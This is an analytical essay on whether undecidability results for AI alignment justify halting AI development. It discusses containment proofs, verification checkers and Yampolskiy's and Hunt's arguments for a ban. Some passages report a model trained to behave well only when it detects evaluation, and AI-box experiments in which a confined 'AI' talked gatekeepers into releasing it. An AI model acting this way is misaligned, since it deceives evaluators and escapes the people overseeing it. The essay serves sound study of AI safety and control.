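# Whether impossibility results for AI alignment justify halting AI development

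## What the impossibility results prove and what they leave open

An impossibility result is a proof that no method of a stated kind can carry out a stated task. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent list of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and that a machine could write out can prove every truth of arithmetic. Five years later, Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Researchers have since extended Turing's result to AI systems, which are also programs, and shown that no program can determine, for every AI system, whether it is safe.

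The theorems have become politically important because some advocates use them to argue against building advanced AI. Several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Many researchers fear that an AGI, or a superintelligence far more capable than people, could cause a catastrophe if its makers failed at alignment, which means getting it to pursue what they intend or what is good for people. These advocates argue that if nobody can prove such a system safe, nobody should ever build one. Others accept the same theorems and draw milder conclusions, or none at all. Much of the disagreement starts with a loose reading of the theorems, which are narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests.

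### One small program and two theorems

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) asks whether a gatekeeper can vet code written by an AI assistant. Its example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward, tests whether each is the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it ever finds one that is not. Opening the safe stands for any forbidden action. The program is a few lines long and nothing in it is hidden. Yet when Pérez-Acle wrote, in November 2026, nobody knew whether it was harmless, because it is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an old and still open claim about even numbers, is true. Running the program does not help much, because no counterexample is known below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> and any test of practical length ends with the safe still shut.

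The same trick works with any computation in place of the search. The program runs the computation and opens the safe if it stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether such programs are safe could also always tell whether computations stop. Turing proved that this second question, the halting problem, is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program and input, so the safety question is undecidable too.

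Rice's theorem (1953) extends this from stopping to nearly everything else a program might do. It states that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. A semantic property depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written. "Never opens the safe" is semantic, while "contains no instruction that opens the safe" can be checked by reading the code. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that alignment becomes such a property once somebody has specified precisely which outputs are acceptable. The theorem then applies because some programs print only acceptable statements and others eventually print a forbidden one.

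The failure is one-sided, which matters for policing software. If a program is unsafe, anyone who watches it long enough will eventually see it do something unsafe, but no amount of watching without incident can prove that a program is safe. Pérez-Acle shows that for some requirements, even violations cannot be confirmed. If the rule is that every request must eventually get an answer, an answer today doesn't prove that the next request will get one, and a missing answer may only be late.

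A common reply is that real computers have finite memory and running time, while the theorems concern programs without these limits. Strictly speaking, this is correct, because if a program is limited to *T* steps, a checker can run it for *T* steps and see what it does. But a program can also run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is wrong. Pérez-Acle uses this to show that a checker that is right about every program must run for roughly all *T* steps on some of them. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states, which at *m* = 300 already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the worst case, then, the check is possible in principle but would take too long for anyone to finish.

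The impossibility results don't establish how often the worst case occurs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Among those whose behaviour he could settle, about 1.6% performed the forbidden operation, and a test that monitored each program for 128 steps caught all of them. He concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarially constructed programs, not typical ones. But random programs are a poor stand-in for AI systems, and a capable AI might one day write code with the checker in mind, which is the situation where the hard cases arise.

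### Four claims that get run together

The theorems show that no algorithm can verify all systems. Arguments about AI often combine this result with three claims that do not follow from it: that a particular system cannot be verified, that the system is unsafe, and that nobody can build a safe one.

Undecidability is a property of a question about infinitely many programs. The same question about a single program has a fixed answer, which somebody may find. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture, for example, would certify the safe-opening program without contradicting Turing's theorem. Other programs are trivial to verify. A two-instruction program that loads a number and returns it is safe, as its code shows. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) denies that a genuinely general AI can be permanently certified as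 safe, but grants that one fixed finite system can be verified at one moment. His objection concerns systems that go on to modify themselves.

Verification is decidable for some neural networks, the programs behind current AI, and undecidable for others. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verifying a feedforward network, in which signals pass through once from input to output, is NP-complete even when the network is only four units wide. Some algorithms always reach the right answer, but the running time of every known one can become impractically long as the network grows. When such networks run in a loop, with the output fed back in as input, they can carry out any computation, so the halting problem applies again. An AI agent is typically a language model in a loop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the preprint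 of their later article, that a hard cap on the number of rounds makes the questions decidable again, though answering them may still take a lot of computation.

A missing certificate does not indicate danger either. For any checker that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle's own proof constructs a program that searches for the checker's certificate that the program is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. Any such certificate would therefore be wrong, so the checker never issues it, the search runs forever, and the safe stays shut. The program is safe but uncertified, and it need only be about as long as the checker. Pérez-Acle built four of these programs against four simple checkers and ran each for 100,000 steps, and the safe never opened. His theorems give no probability of harm, and he says explicitly that they do not show deployed agents to be failing.

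Rice's theorem leaves open whether anyone can build a safe system. It applies to "adds two numbers correctly" as much as to "is aligned", yet engineers have built adding machines, because they needed one program that adds and not a method for judging all programs. Melo and colleagues argue that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but that developers may still construct a provably aligned one from parts that have their own proofs. Whether that approach could ever reach AGI is unknown, and so is whether anyone could write the specification it would need. Pessimism about both is reasonable, but it would rest on the state of engineering and the vagueness of human values, and very little on the halting problem.

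### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

A verifier is sound if every system it certifies is safe, and complete if it certifies every safe system. No verifier can be both, because the underlying question is undecidable, as Kalhauge explains in *Introduction*, the opening notes of a university course on program analysis. The terms cause confusion because people who hunt for bugs often call a tool sound when it misses no bug. Kalhauge observes that a sound analysis for rejecting buggy programs is the same as a complete analysis for finding bugs. Here "sound" always means that the verifier never certifies an unsafe system.

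The standard way around undecidability is to give up completeness by letting a tool answer "don't know" as well as yes and no. *Handout 9 (Static Analysis)*, from King's College London, jokingly points out that this makes even the halting problem manageable, since the tool could answer "don't know" every time. The difficulty is in making that answer rare. *Static Program Analysis*, lecture notes that draw on those of the computer scientist Tom Reps, gives an example of how it arises. Suppose a checker tracks only whether each number is positive, negative or zero. Given a positive *x*, it must find the sign of *x* + (−*x*). The sum of a positive and a negative number can have any sign, so the checker records "unknown", although this sum is always zero. If a program opened a safe whenever the sum differed from zero, the checker would raise a false alarm. But it would never approve a dangerous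 program, because the behaviors it considers possible always include everything the program actually does.

Checkers of this type give real guarantees. Møller and Schwartzbach's textbook *Static Program Analysis* contrasts them with testing, which may reveal errors but cannot show their absence, whereas an analysis with the right approximations covers every possible execution. The Linux kernel relies on one such checker, the eBPF verifier, which accepts only extension programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

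Pérez-Acle states the general condition in a line of set theory. Let *P* be the set of safe programs and *O* the set of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to let in. The gatekeeper then needs a set *A*, with membership that a machine can decide, such that

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

If *O* is the whole of *P*, no such *A* exists, which restates the impossibility theorem. If the gatekeeper has to admit only some safe programs, *A* may exist, but it leaves out other safe programs. The share left out varies a lot with the method. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest rule available, which admits a machine only if it contains no forbidden operation, on every miniature machine with three, four or five states. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. More refined sound methods, applied to all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language,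 certified 98.2% for safety without a mistake.

For advanced AI, then, the important question is whether *A* contains any system worth building. A checker that returns "don't know" for every capable system is consistent with the theorems but useless. Turing's and Rice's theorems do not settle whether developers can build a better one.

### Limits of computation and limits of evidence

Rice's theorem is one of several dozen results that Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected and sorted. They trace most of them to a mismatch of size, as when someone tries to capture infinitely many truths with finite means, and they distinguish five kinds:

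- Deduction: proofs and programs fall short of all the truths there are. Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's theorems belong here, as does the 2021 proof that superintelligence cannot be contained.
- Indistinguishability: different causes produce the same data, so that no amount of data separates them. Observed behaviour, for instance, does not by itself reveal which part comes from a person's preferences and which from the way that person plans.
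- Induction: a finite stock of experience fits many theories. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning algorithms do equally well when one averages over all possible problems.
- Trade-offs: several desirable features cannot hold together, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems.
- Intractability: an answer exists, but reaching it takes more time or memory than anyone has.

Brcic and Yampolskiy consider the deductive results the most damning for AI safety because, in their view, those results rule out any 100% guarantee. They add that such a guarantee is also impossible because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. Probabilistic guarantees are still possible, they write, but they leave open how much is enough, a question that reminds them of Pascal's wager.

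The deductive theorems rule out a universal method for certifying AI systems, but they don't rule out a proof about one chosen system, which would be certain if its assumptions held. Such a proof still can't give an unconditional guarantee, because it covers a mathematical description that may be wrong about the hardware or the people using it. That limit applies equally to bridges and has nothing to do with computability. The survey also acknowledges weaknesses more openly than some of those who cite it. It reports that certain theorems are too specific or rely on unstated assumptions, and it notes that Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable would apply just as well to controlling a human being, or oneself.

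The five kinds should also be kept apart because they don't all assume the same access to the model. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper knows the rule exactly, reads the whole program and has unlimited time, so the only obstacle is computation. People who assess a current AI model see only its answers to a finite number of prompts, and *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a limit on what those answers can show. Suppose two models can detect signs that they are being evaluated. One behaves well everywhere, and the other behaves well only when the signs are present. Both produce the same distribution of results under test, so no score computed from those results can tell them apart, however much computing power the evaluators have. As evidence that this can happen in practice, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which complied perfectly when prompts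 openly signalled an evaluation and less dependably when the same intent was only implicit.

This theorem applies only if the model can tell testing from use and evaluators can observe only its behaviour. Evidence from inside the model might distinguish systems that behave identically in tests. Developers can avoid a computational limit such as the halting problem by choosing systems that are easier to analyse, but no extra evidence about an arbitrary program will remove that limit. So people who cite the halting problem to explain why a chatbot's good test scores prove little are right about the scores, but this theorem is the one that supports their conclusion.

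### The argument for a halt

The case for stopping AI development on the strength of these results rarely appears with all its steps written out. It needs at least three premises:

1. No one can guarantee that an advanced AI system will be safe.
2. No one should build a system that could cause a catastrophe unless someone can guarantee its safety.
3. A halt to AI development is achievable, and less bad than the risk it would remove.

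If all three hold, AI development should halt.

The theorems bear only on premise 1, and they don't establish it on their own. They show that no algorithm can verify all systems. To conclude that no one can guarantee a particular advanced AI system, one must also assume that it will be among those that no available checker can certify. Some people defend this assumption by pointing to how general such systems are. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues among other things that human values differ between people, change over time and may shift under the influence of AI itself, so there is no fixed target to verify against. These are serious arguments, and a reader may find them convincing, but they rest on judgements about AI and people and lack the certainty of a proof.

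How long a halt would last depends on which reason supports premise 1. If a theorem rules out the guarantee, waiting achieves nothing and the halt has to be a permanent ban. If the obstacle is present ignorance, the natural conclusion is a moratorium that ends when a stated condition is met. Großmann quotes a 2026 call by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, to stop development until the alignment problem has been solved. That demand makes sense only if the problem has a solution, so it cannot rest on a proof that there is none. Großmann himself thinks a general solution may never come, and he cites undecidability results in support while acknowledging that they concern the worst case. He recommends continuous monitoring and more resilient institutions instead of a halt, arguing that waiting for a solution would delay measures already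 needed.

He can do this because premises 2 and 3 contain no mathematics. Premise 2 is a moral rule about imposing risk. It would forbid every new medicine if applied to all risks, so its defenders limit it to harms on the scale of extinction, which nobody could learn from. Premise 3 is a political forecast and a comparison of downsides.

Common responses to the theorems differ in which premise, if any, they reject. Supporters of a permanent ban accept all three and treat the lack of a guarantee as permanent. Supporters of probabilistic safety reject the demand for a guarantee and would accept a low enough estimated chance of failure, but they must then say how low it has to be and who estimates it. A third group would restrict development to verifiable designs. They reject premise 1 for systems built to be checked and often accept premise 2 for all other systems, which could currently include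 every large language model in use.

The remaining response is to treat the proofs as irrelevant. On this view, theorems about arbitrary programs are no more informative about the next AI model than about the next spreadsheet, and the decision whether to halt should depend on test results, past incidents and expert judgement. People who hold this view can still favour a halt if they think that other evidence shows enough danger.

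## The 2021 proof that superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no algorithm can reliably stop a superintelligence from harming people. This impossibility result made the news. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021, but the same proof had circulated in a preprint of the same title (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). The proof is short and correct, but it concerns programs in general, and the argument for applying it to superintelligence is much weaker.

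The paper starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, which divides proposals for control into those that limit what the machine can do, for instance by cutting its connections or running it on poor hardware, and those that shape its goals. Bostrom described how each could fail. Alfonseca and colleagues set those failures aside and suppose that someone has perfectly contained a superintelligence, so that experts can examine it before deciding whether to release it. They also suppose that someone has defined harm precisely enough for a computer to use. They argue that even then, nobody could rely on the examination to give the right answer.

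### A program that computes first and does harm afterwards

In the paper, a machine is a program *R* that receives a description *D* of the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. The proof uses two functions. Harm(*R*, *D*) returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm people and "false" if it would not. Harm must always finish and always be right. Control(*R*, *D*) calls Harm, blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise.

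Control depends entirely on Harm, so it is enough to show that Harm cannot exist. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and write a new program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    run HarmHumans
```

HarmHumans stands for any procedure that hurts people and finishes in a finite time. The first line is harmless, because *T* only computes and has no connection to the outside world. If *T* eventually stops, HaltHarm moves on to its second line and people get hurt. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the second line and nobody does. Therefore

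Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = true if and only if *T* stops on *I*.

A working Harm would therefore solve the halting problem. For any *T* and *I*, running Harm on HaltHarm would show whether *T* stops on *I*, without running HaltHarm itself. Turing proved that no program can do this for every *T* and *I*, so nobody can write Harm.

HaltHarm works like Pérez-Acle's safe-opening program, except that its second line harms people. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) traced the core of the idea to Rice's work in 1953. Their main reply was that engineers study particular programs, while the theorem concerns arbitrary ones. That is true, but in this proof *R* is always the same program, HaltHarm, and only its input changes. The safety of a single, fully known program can therefore be undecidable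 if it accepts unlimited inputs. This happens with HaltHarm because it runs whatever computation it receives and then harms people regardless of the result, which few engineers would build a program to do.

### From all programs to a superintelligence

To extend the argument from HaltHarm to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other program, and that its programming language contains an operation that harms humans. They infer that a superintelligence is, for their purposes, at least as varied as the set of all Turing machines, and conclude that containing it is an uncomputable problem.

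The inference has a gap, because a program can meet the assumption of being able to simulate every Turing machine and still be harmless. For example, an interpreter could run any program it receives inside a simulation, discard the result and never call HarmHumans itself. If a simulated program called HarmHumans, some numbers would change inside the simulation and nothing would happen outside it. For the proof to apply, a superintelligence would have to execute arbitrary programs outside a simulation, where their calls to HarmHumans could cause real harm.

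CSER made the same objection in engineering terms, arguing that developers could design an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a machine that kept running random programs would hardly seem superintelligent. The objection is sound, although the restriction would be more limiting now than it seemed in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run their own code. CSER also acknowledged that a complex AI could be unpredictable in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk.

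Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the programs but rejected the idea. They wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, whereas a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general language and the state of the world as its input. They may be right, but this is a judgement about which machines would be useful, and they do not prove it.

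### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper's second result is that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. The paper argues that some programs are superintelligent and others are not, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can correctly classify every program.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, rejects this argument. Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, which depend on what a program outputs, and Fox thinks that intelligence also depends on speed. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, he suggests, people would think less of its intelligence, though its answers might be impressive. Since adding pointless loops slows a program down without changing its output, two programs with identical outputs could differ in intelligence, and Rice's theorem would not apply. Fox offers the dependence on speed as a conjecture and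 concludes only that the question is open.

The undecidability probably survives his objection, because the trick behind HaltHarm also works here. If *S* is a superintelligent program, we can modify it so that, when it receives a question *n* characters long, it first runs *T* on *I* for *n* steps. If *T* stops within those steps, the modified program answers with nonsense. Otherwise, *S* answers. The extra steps take about as long as reading the question, so they barely slow the program. If *T* never stops, the modified program is as intelligent as *S*. If *T* does stop, the modified program gives nonsense answers to all questions above a certain length. An algorithm that could recognise superintelligence would therefore also solve the halting problem.

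The second result fails if superintelligence is defined as passing a finite exam, with a fixed list of questions and a time limit for each, because anyone could then test for it by giving the exam. People who assess AI systems already work in roughly this way, so the result does little to stop them from recognizing a superintelligence.

Fox agrees with the paper that harm is undecidable if it depends only on a program's outputs. But he would define containment more strictly, so that it also excludes a program that writes a dangerous secret into its memory and erases it before answering, since someone watching the memory could read the secret. Rice's theorem does not settle whether this stricter property is decidable, though Fox suspects it is not.

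### Three assumptions and one real machine

The proof about Harm needs three assumptions:

- Memory and time are unlimited, so a program can run forever without repeating itself.
- The checker must handle every program and every input, including those that somebody designed to defeat it.
- The checker must always answer yes or no, and must never be wrong.

The first fails for any single system on real hardware, because finite memory allows only finitely many states. If the input is fixed and no chance is involved, the machine must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. A checker that follows the machine until it stops or repeats a state has covered everything it will ever do. If the machine also takes readings from sensors, the checker must follow every possible reading from every state, which takes longer but still finishes. The question is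 therefore decidable, given a precise definition of harm.

Testing a language model on every possible prompt is infeasible. A model that accepts a million tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> possible full-length prompts. A checker that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>. A guarantee for such a model therefore requires a proof that covers enormous numbers of cases at once.

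The paper's busy beaver example shows the difference between a general method and a single case. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most marks on a blank tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. In the journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues explain that the question can still be settled for a given number of states, but that the method must become more complex without limit as the number grows. When they wrote, the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others were unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof and confirmed the record, but the general problem remains undecidable. The six-state record holder cited in the paper ran for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps.

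"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" relaxes the third assumption in a passage that the 2016 preprint lacks. The passage notes that people handle other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that the best case for containment is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The 2016 abstract argued that containment was impossible in principle, while the 2021 abstract argues this only of "total containment", although the title still makes the stronger claim.

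### The press release and the headlines

Publicity for the paper repeated the claim in its title. *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release from the Max Planck Society, where two of the authors worked, states that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". Further down, it gives the actual theorem, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would produce harm. The release omits the error rate and presents the two claims as one finding, although the theorem rules out only an algorithm that works for all programs, not every means of controlling any superintelligence.

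The release also quoted a co-author, Iyad Rahwan, who said a containment algorithm would be unusable because it might never finish, and nobody could tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. A checker that simulates a program does have this defect, but a deadline fixes it. The operator can decline to run any program that the checker hasn't ruled on within, say, an hour.

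News outlets varied in how accurately they described the research. The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) at least mentioned algorithms in its headline. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That’s the Good News* (2021) reposted the opening of an IEEE Spectrum article, which said the research "quashes any hope" of detecting such an AI on the verge of its creation. That claim goes well beyond the second result, even if one accepts the proof.

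The headline of Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021) answered its own question with "No". The article, however, quoted an email from Manuel Alfonseca, the paper's first author, who wrote that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all", which is much closer to the theorem. Alfonseca himself seems to have been more pessimistic. When Motherboard covered the preprint, its reporter observed that even if one algorithm cannot predict another's behaviour, people might still build an AI that behaves properly from the start. Alfonseca replied that he did not believe anyone could make sure that a superintelligence would never cause harm. That was his opinion, which the proof does not establish.

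### What people used the proof for

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" recommends no policy. It points out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee. For example, nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a chain of events that transmits missile launch codes, but people still use their phones. According to the paper, it is not obvious whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and computability theory cannot answer that question.

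The first policy worry about the paper was that it might harm safety research. CSER warned that, if the popular summaries were right, funders would have to move money away from formal verification and AI safety, since both fields would be pursuing an impossible goal. It wrote its reply to defend that work. Some later writing on containment, which like CSER's reply makes no case for halting AI development, starts from the error rate instead. It argues that developers should give up on absolute control and spend their time, money and computing power on detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour.

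Some people did call for a pause because they thought control was impossible, but they relied on other work. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), by Yampolskiy and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt, bases its appeal on a paper by Yampolskiy, as does Hunt's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* in Scientific American. Neither article mentions Alfonseca's proof.

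The proof in "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" does not depend on how severe the harm is. It would work equally well if HarmHumans deleted one photograph. If undecidability alone justified banning a technology, it would justify banning phones, which are also general-purpose computers. An argument for a halt must establish the size and likelihood of the catastrophe by other means. The theorem adds only that there can be no universal checker to prevent it.

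Given this result, a legislature cannot sensibly require a regulator to run an automatic test that gives the correct verdict on every possible AI system by a fixed date. It has to specify what happens to systems the test cannot classify.

### Refusing to run what the checker cannot clear

The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The impossibility comes from the second requirement. If the operator drops that requirement, the simplest rule is to run *R* on *D* only when a sound checker has certified the run as safe, and to refuse if the checker raises an alarm, answers "don't know" or misses its deadline. Nothing harmful then runs, as long as the definition of harm and the checker's model of the world are right. This does not contradict Turing's theorem.

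Such a checker could approve HaltHarm when *T* is an obvious endless loop, but would refuse it when *T* stops after ten steps. Its "positive error rate" can therefore consist entirely of refusals of safe programs, like Pérez-Acle's safe but uncertified ones.

At the extreme, an operator can contain a superintelligence perfectly by refusing to switch it on. The paper similarly concedes that an AI sealed in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, would be safe but useless. One less extreme option, which Yampolskiy suggested in 2012, is to let the AI answer only yes or no. This limits its outputs without requiring anyone to predict what it will compute. The weak point is the person who acts on the answers. Fox recalls five experiments from 2002 in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, through a chat window,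 to release him. He succeeded in three of them.

A rule that required proof that a system will never cause harm would keep all of today's large language models switched off, because no available checker can provide that proof. The rule would amount to a moratorium that ended for each system when a sound checker cleared it, and the 2021 proof does not imply that this would never happen. If the regulator accepted good test results instead of a proof, many more systems would pass, and some of those might be harmful.

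## Yampolskiy's and Hunt's case for stopping because safety can only be probabilistic

Alfonseca and colleagues allowed that people might contain a superintelligence if they accepted a small error rate. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher in Hawaii, think even a small error rate is too high, because a superintelligence's first serious failure could kill everyone. Yampolskiy argues that nobody will ever be able to control such a machine, and he wants a permanent ban. Hunt used Yampolskiy's work to call for a moratorium and later sued OpenAI.

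### What Yampolskiy means by control

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which he revised for a journal as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy asks whether people can stay safely in charge of a machine more intelligent than they are and still benefit from it. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

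- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Implicit control: the car pulls over at the first safe place.
- Aligned control: the car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it judges that exercise would do them good.

With each step down the list, the car needs more judgement and the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy argues that no point on this scale gives people both safety and control. A machine that obeys literally will carry out foolish and malicious orders, while one that overrides bad orders takes the decision away from people.

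The trade-off is real, but people accept it elsewhere. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment overrides its customer's order, and most customers are glad it does. Yampolskiy replies, in an interview for the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), that people have roughly equal power. Nobody has ever produced a perfectly safe human being, he says, but a group can restrain one person who turns on the others, and it could not restrain something vastly more intelligent. This is a serious reply, but it relies on a claim about how large the gap in power will be, which the argument from the four kinds of control does not establish. The 2020 paper grants that losing control would not necessarily mean extinction, only that people would no longer make the decisions.

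### Which steps Yampolskiy proves

One of Yampolskiy's arguments against explicit control is a paradox. If an AI is given the order "Disobey!" and obeys, it has disobeyed; if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. So no AI can obey every possible order. The reasoning is valid, but it applies equally to a person who takes orders. An AI that replied that the order made no sense would fail Yampolskiy's test of control without endangering anyone.

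Most of Yampolskiy's case concerns the tools he thinks control requires. In slides for a Kentucky legislative committee, Yampolskiy (2023) listed, among others, explainability (accurate explanations of the system's decisions), comprehensibility (operators' ability to understand those explanations), predictability (advance knowledge of what the system will do), verifiability (a way to check that it meets its specification) and unambiguous communication (instructions that can be read in only one way). He argues that each of these tools has limits and that control fails without them. His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, takes its title from this argument.

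Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

Control requires only the weaker knowledge that none of the decisions will be catastrophic. Chess, Yampolskiy's favourite example, shows the difference. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that he could not predict a stronger chess player's moves, only that it would win. He could also predict that a chess program would make only legal moves, if its software allowed no others. The proof doesn't show whether anyone can build a similarly reliable constraint into a system that acts in the world, which is a hard question.

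Yampolskiy maintains that Rice's theorem matters in practice for verifying AI, despite CSER's objection that developers don't have to deal with arbitrary programs. The best support for this is a point from the same 2026 interview, that nobody writes the behaviour of a modern AI line by line. Developers train it on data and then study the result, as biologists would study a new species. They choose the training process, but the program it produces may be about as hard to check as an arbitrary one. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will verify systems built this way, but it does not apply to systems designed for verification from the start.

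Yampolskiy also holds that "every security system will eventually fail", but he generalises this from the history of computer security and has no theorem to prove it. Other parts of the case rest on analogy. When the interviewer compared people facing superintelligence to squirrels trying to control humans, Yampolskiy liked the example. It conveys the gap in intelligence well, but squirrels, unlike AI developers, did not choose what humans would learn.

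The journal version's abstract accurately describes its contents as "arguments as well as supporting evidence", but publicity has overstated the case. The episode page for The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods* presents safe general superintelligence as a "mathematical impossibility", and Yampolskiy himself compares it to a perpetual motion machine. He describes a "perpetual safety machine" that would never make a mistake, however much it changed and whoever attacked it. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, a law that has survived every test. No comparable law implies that control must fail. The closest results are the theorems about predicting every decision and verifying every program, which prove much less.

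### From limited moratoriums to a permanent ban

Yampolskiy's policy views have hardened. In 2020 he wrote that limited moratoriums and even partial bans on some kinds of AI deserved consideration. He also urged safety researchers to keep going, because mathematicians had not given up after Gödel and more work could make AI safer, even if never completely safe. By September 2026 he was saying on The Great Simplification that "a pause is not enough" and that nobody should ever create general superintelligence.

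This is consistent with his view that control is impossible in principle, but his forecasts in the same interview seem to matter too. Yampolskiy said that leading companies were beginning to automate their own research, and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could start around 2027. Someone who accepted all his impossibility arguments but expected superintelligence in 200 years would have much less reason to demand a ban now.

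Interviewers often quote Yampolskiy's estimate that AI has a greater than 99% chance of causing human extinction. He explained that the number "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence" and that the individual nines have no meaning. He compared it to the odds of building a perpetual motion machine, which anyone would put at zero. He is therefore restating his impossibility claim, together with the assumption that an uncontrolled superintelligence would eventually do something fatal, so the figure is not independent evidence for his conclusion.

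The ban he wants would exempt narrow AI. Developers would stop training systems on all available data to be as capable as possible, and would instead train each one for a single job, such as predicting how proteins fold, with a human deciding how to use it. He argues that a tester can list the edge cases for a program that schedules flights, such as a departure after the date on which the traveller has to arrive, but that nobody can do this for a system that discovers new physics.

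This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, which applies to programs that schedule flights as much as to programs that do physics. Yampolskiy tolerates narrow AI because its mistakes are easier to anticipate and people would survive them. He therefore accepts probabilistic safety when the stakes are low enough, and his case for a ban depends on the stakes at least as much as on the mathematics. He also needs a boundary between the systems to allow and the systems to ban. A narrow system that designs proteins might help someone design a toxin, and today's large language models are general without being superintelligent.

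Yampolskiy is surprisingly casual about whether a ban is achievable. "Not doing things is very easy," he told the interviewer, though he added that companies would have to stop simultaneously, under pressure from the United States and China. He expects self-interest to help, because a government that builds something more capable than all of humanity will lose its own power. Only leaders who already believe they could not control such a system would find that argument persuasive.

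### Hunt's argument, premise by premise

Hunt's essay in Scientific American, written soon after the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023, relies on the journal version of Yampolskiy's paper. Its reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. AI will soon match human intelligence and then improve itself into a superintelligence, "essentially overnight".
2. People cannot understand or predict such a system, so they cannot control it.
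3. Any safety measure will therefore be only probabilistic.
4. A superintelligence will exploit any gap in its safeguards, however small, so probabilistic measures are unacceptable.
5. Safety work encourages developers to continue, because they assume that somebody will find a solution in time.

Hunt concludes that the whole world should pause the development of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, while it debates AI safety.

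Premise 1 is a forecast, and Hunt pushed it too far. He wondered whether the sudden leap had already happened, citing rumours about an OpenAI project called Q*. It had not, and almost three years later Yampolskiy still thought the process had yet to start and did not know how long it would take. AI has advanced very quickly since Hunt wrote, but over months and years, which has given people some chance to notice failures and respond. A slower rise weakens the case for requiring perfection at the first attempt, but doesn't remove it.

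Premises 2 and 3 rely on Yampolskiy's argument, so they have the same gaps. Premise 3 is still easy to accept on its own, since even a formal proof applies to a model of the world that may be wrong. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that real-world safety will be probabilistic, but they disagree about whether it can be good enough.

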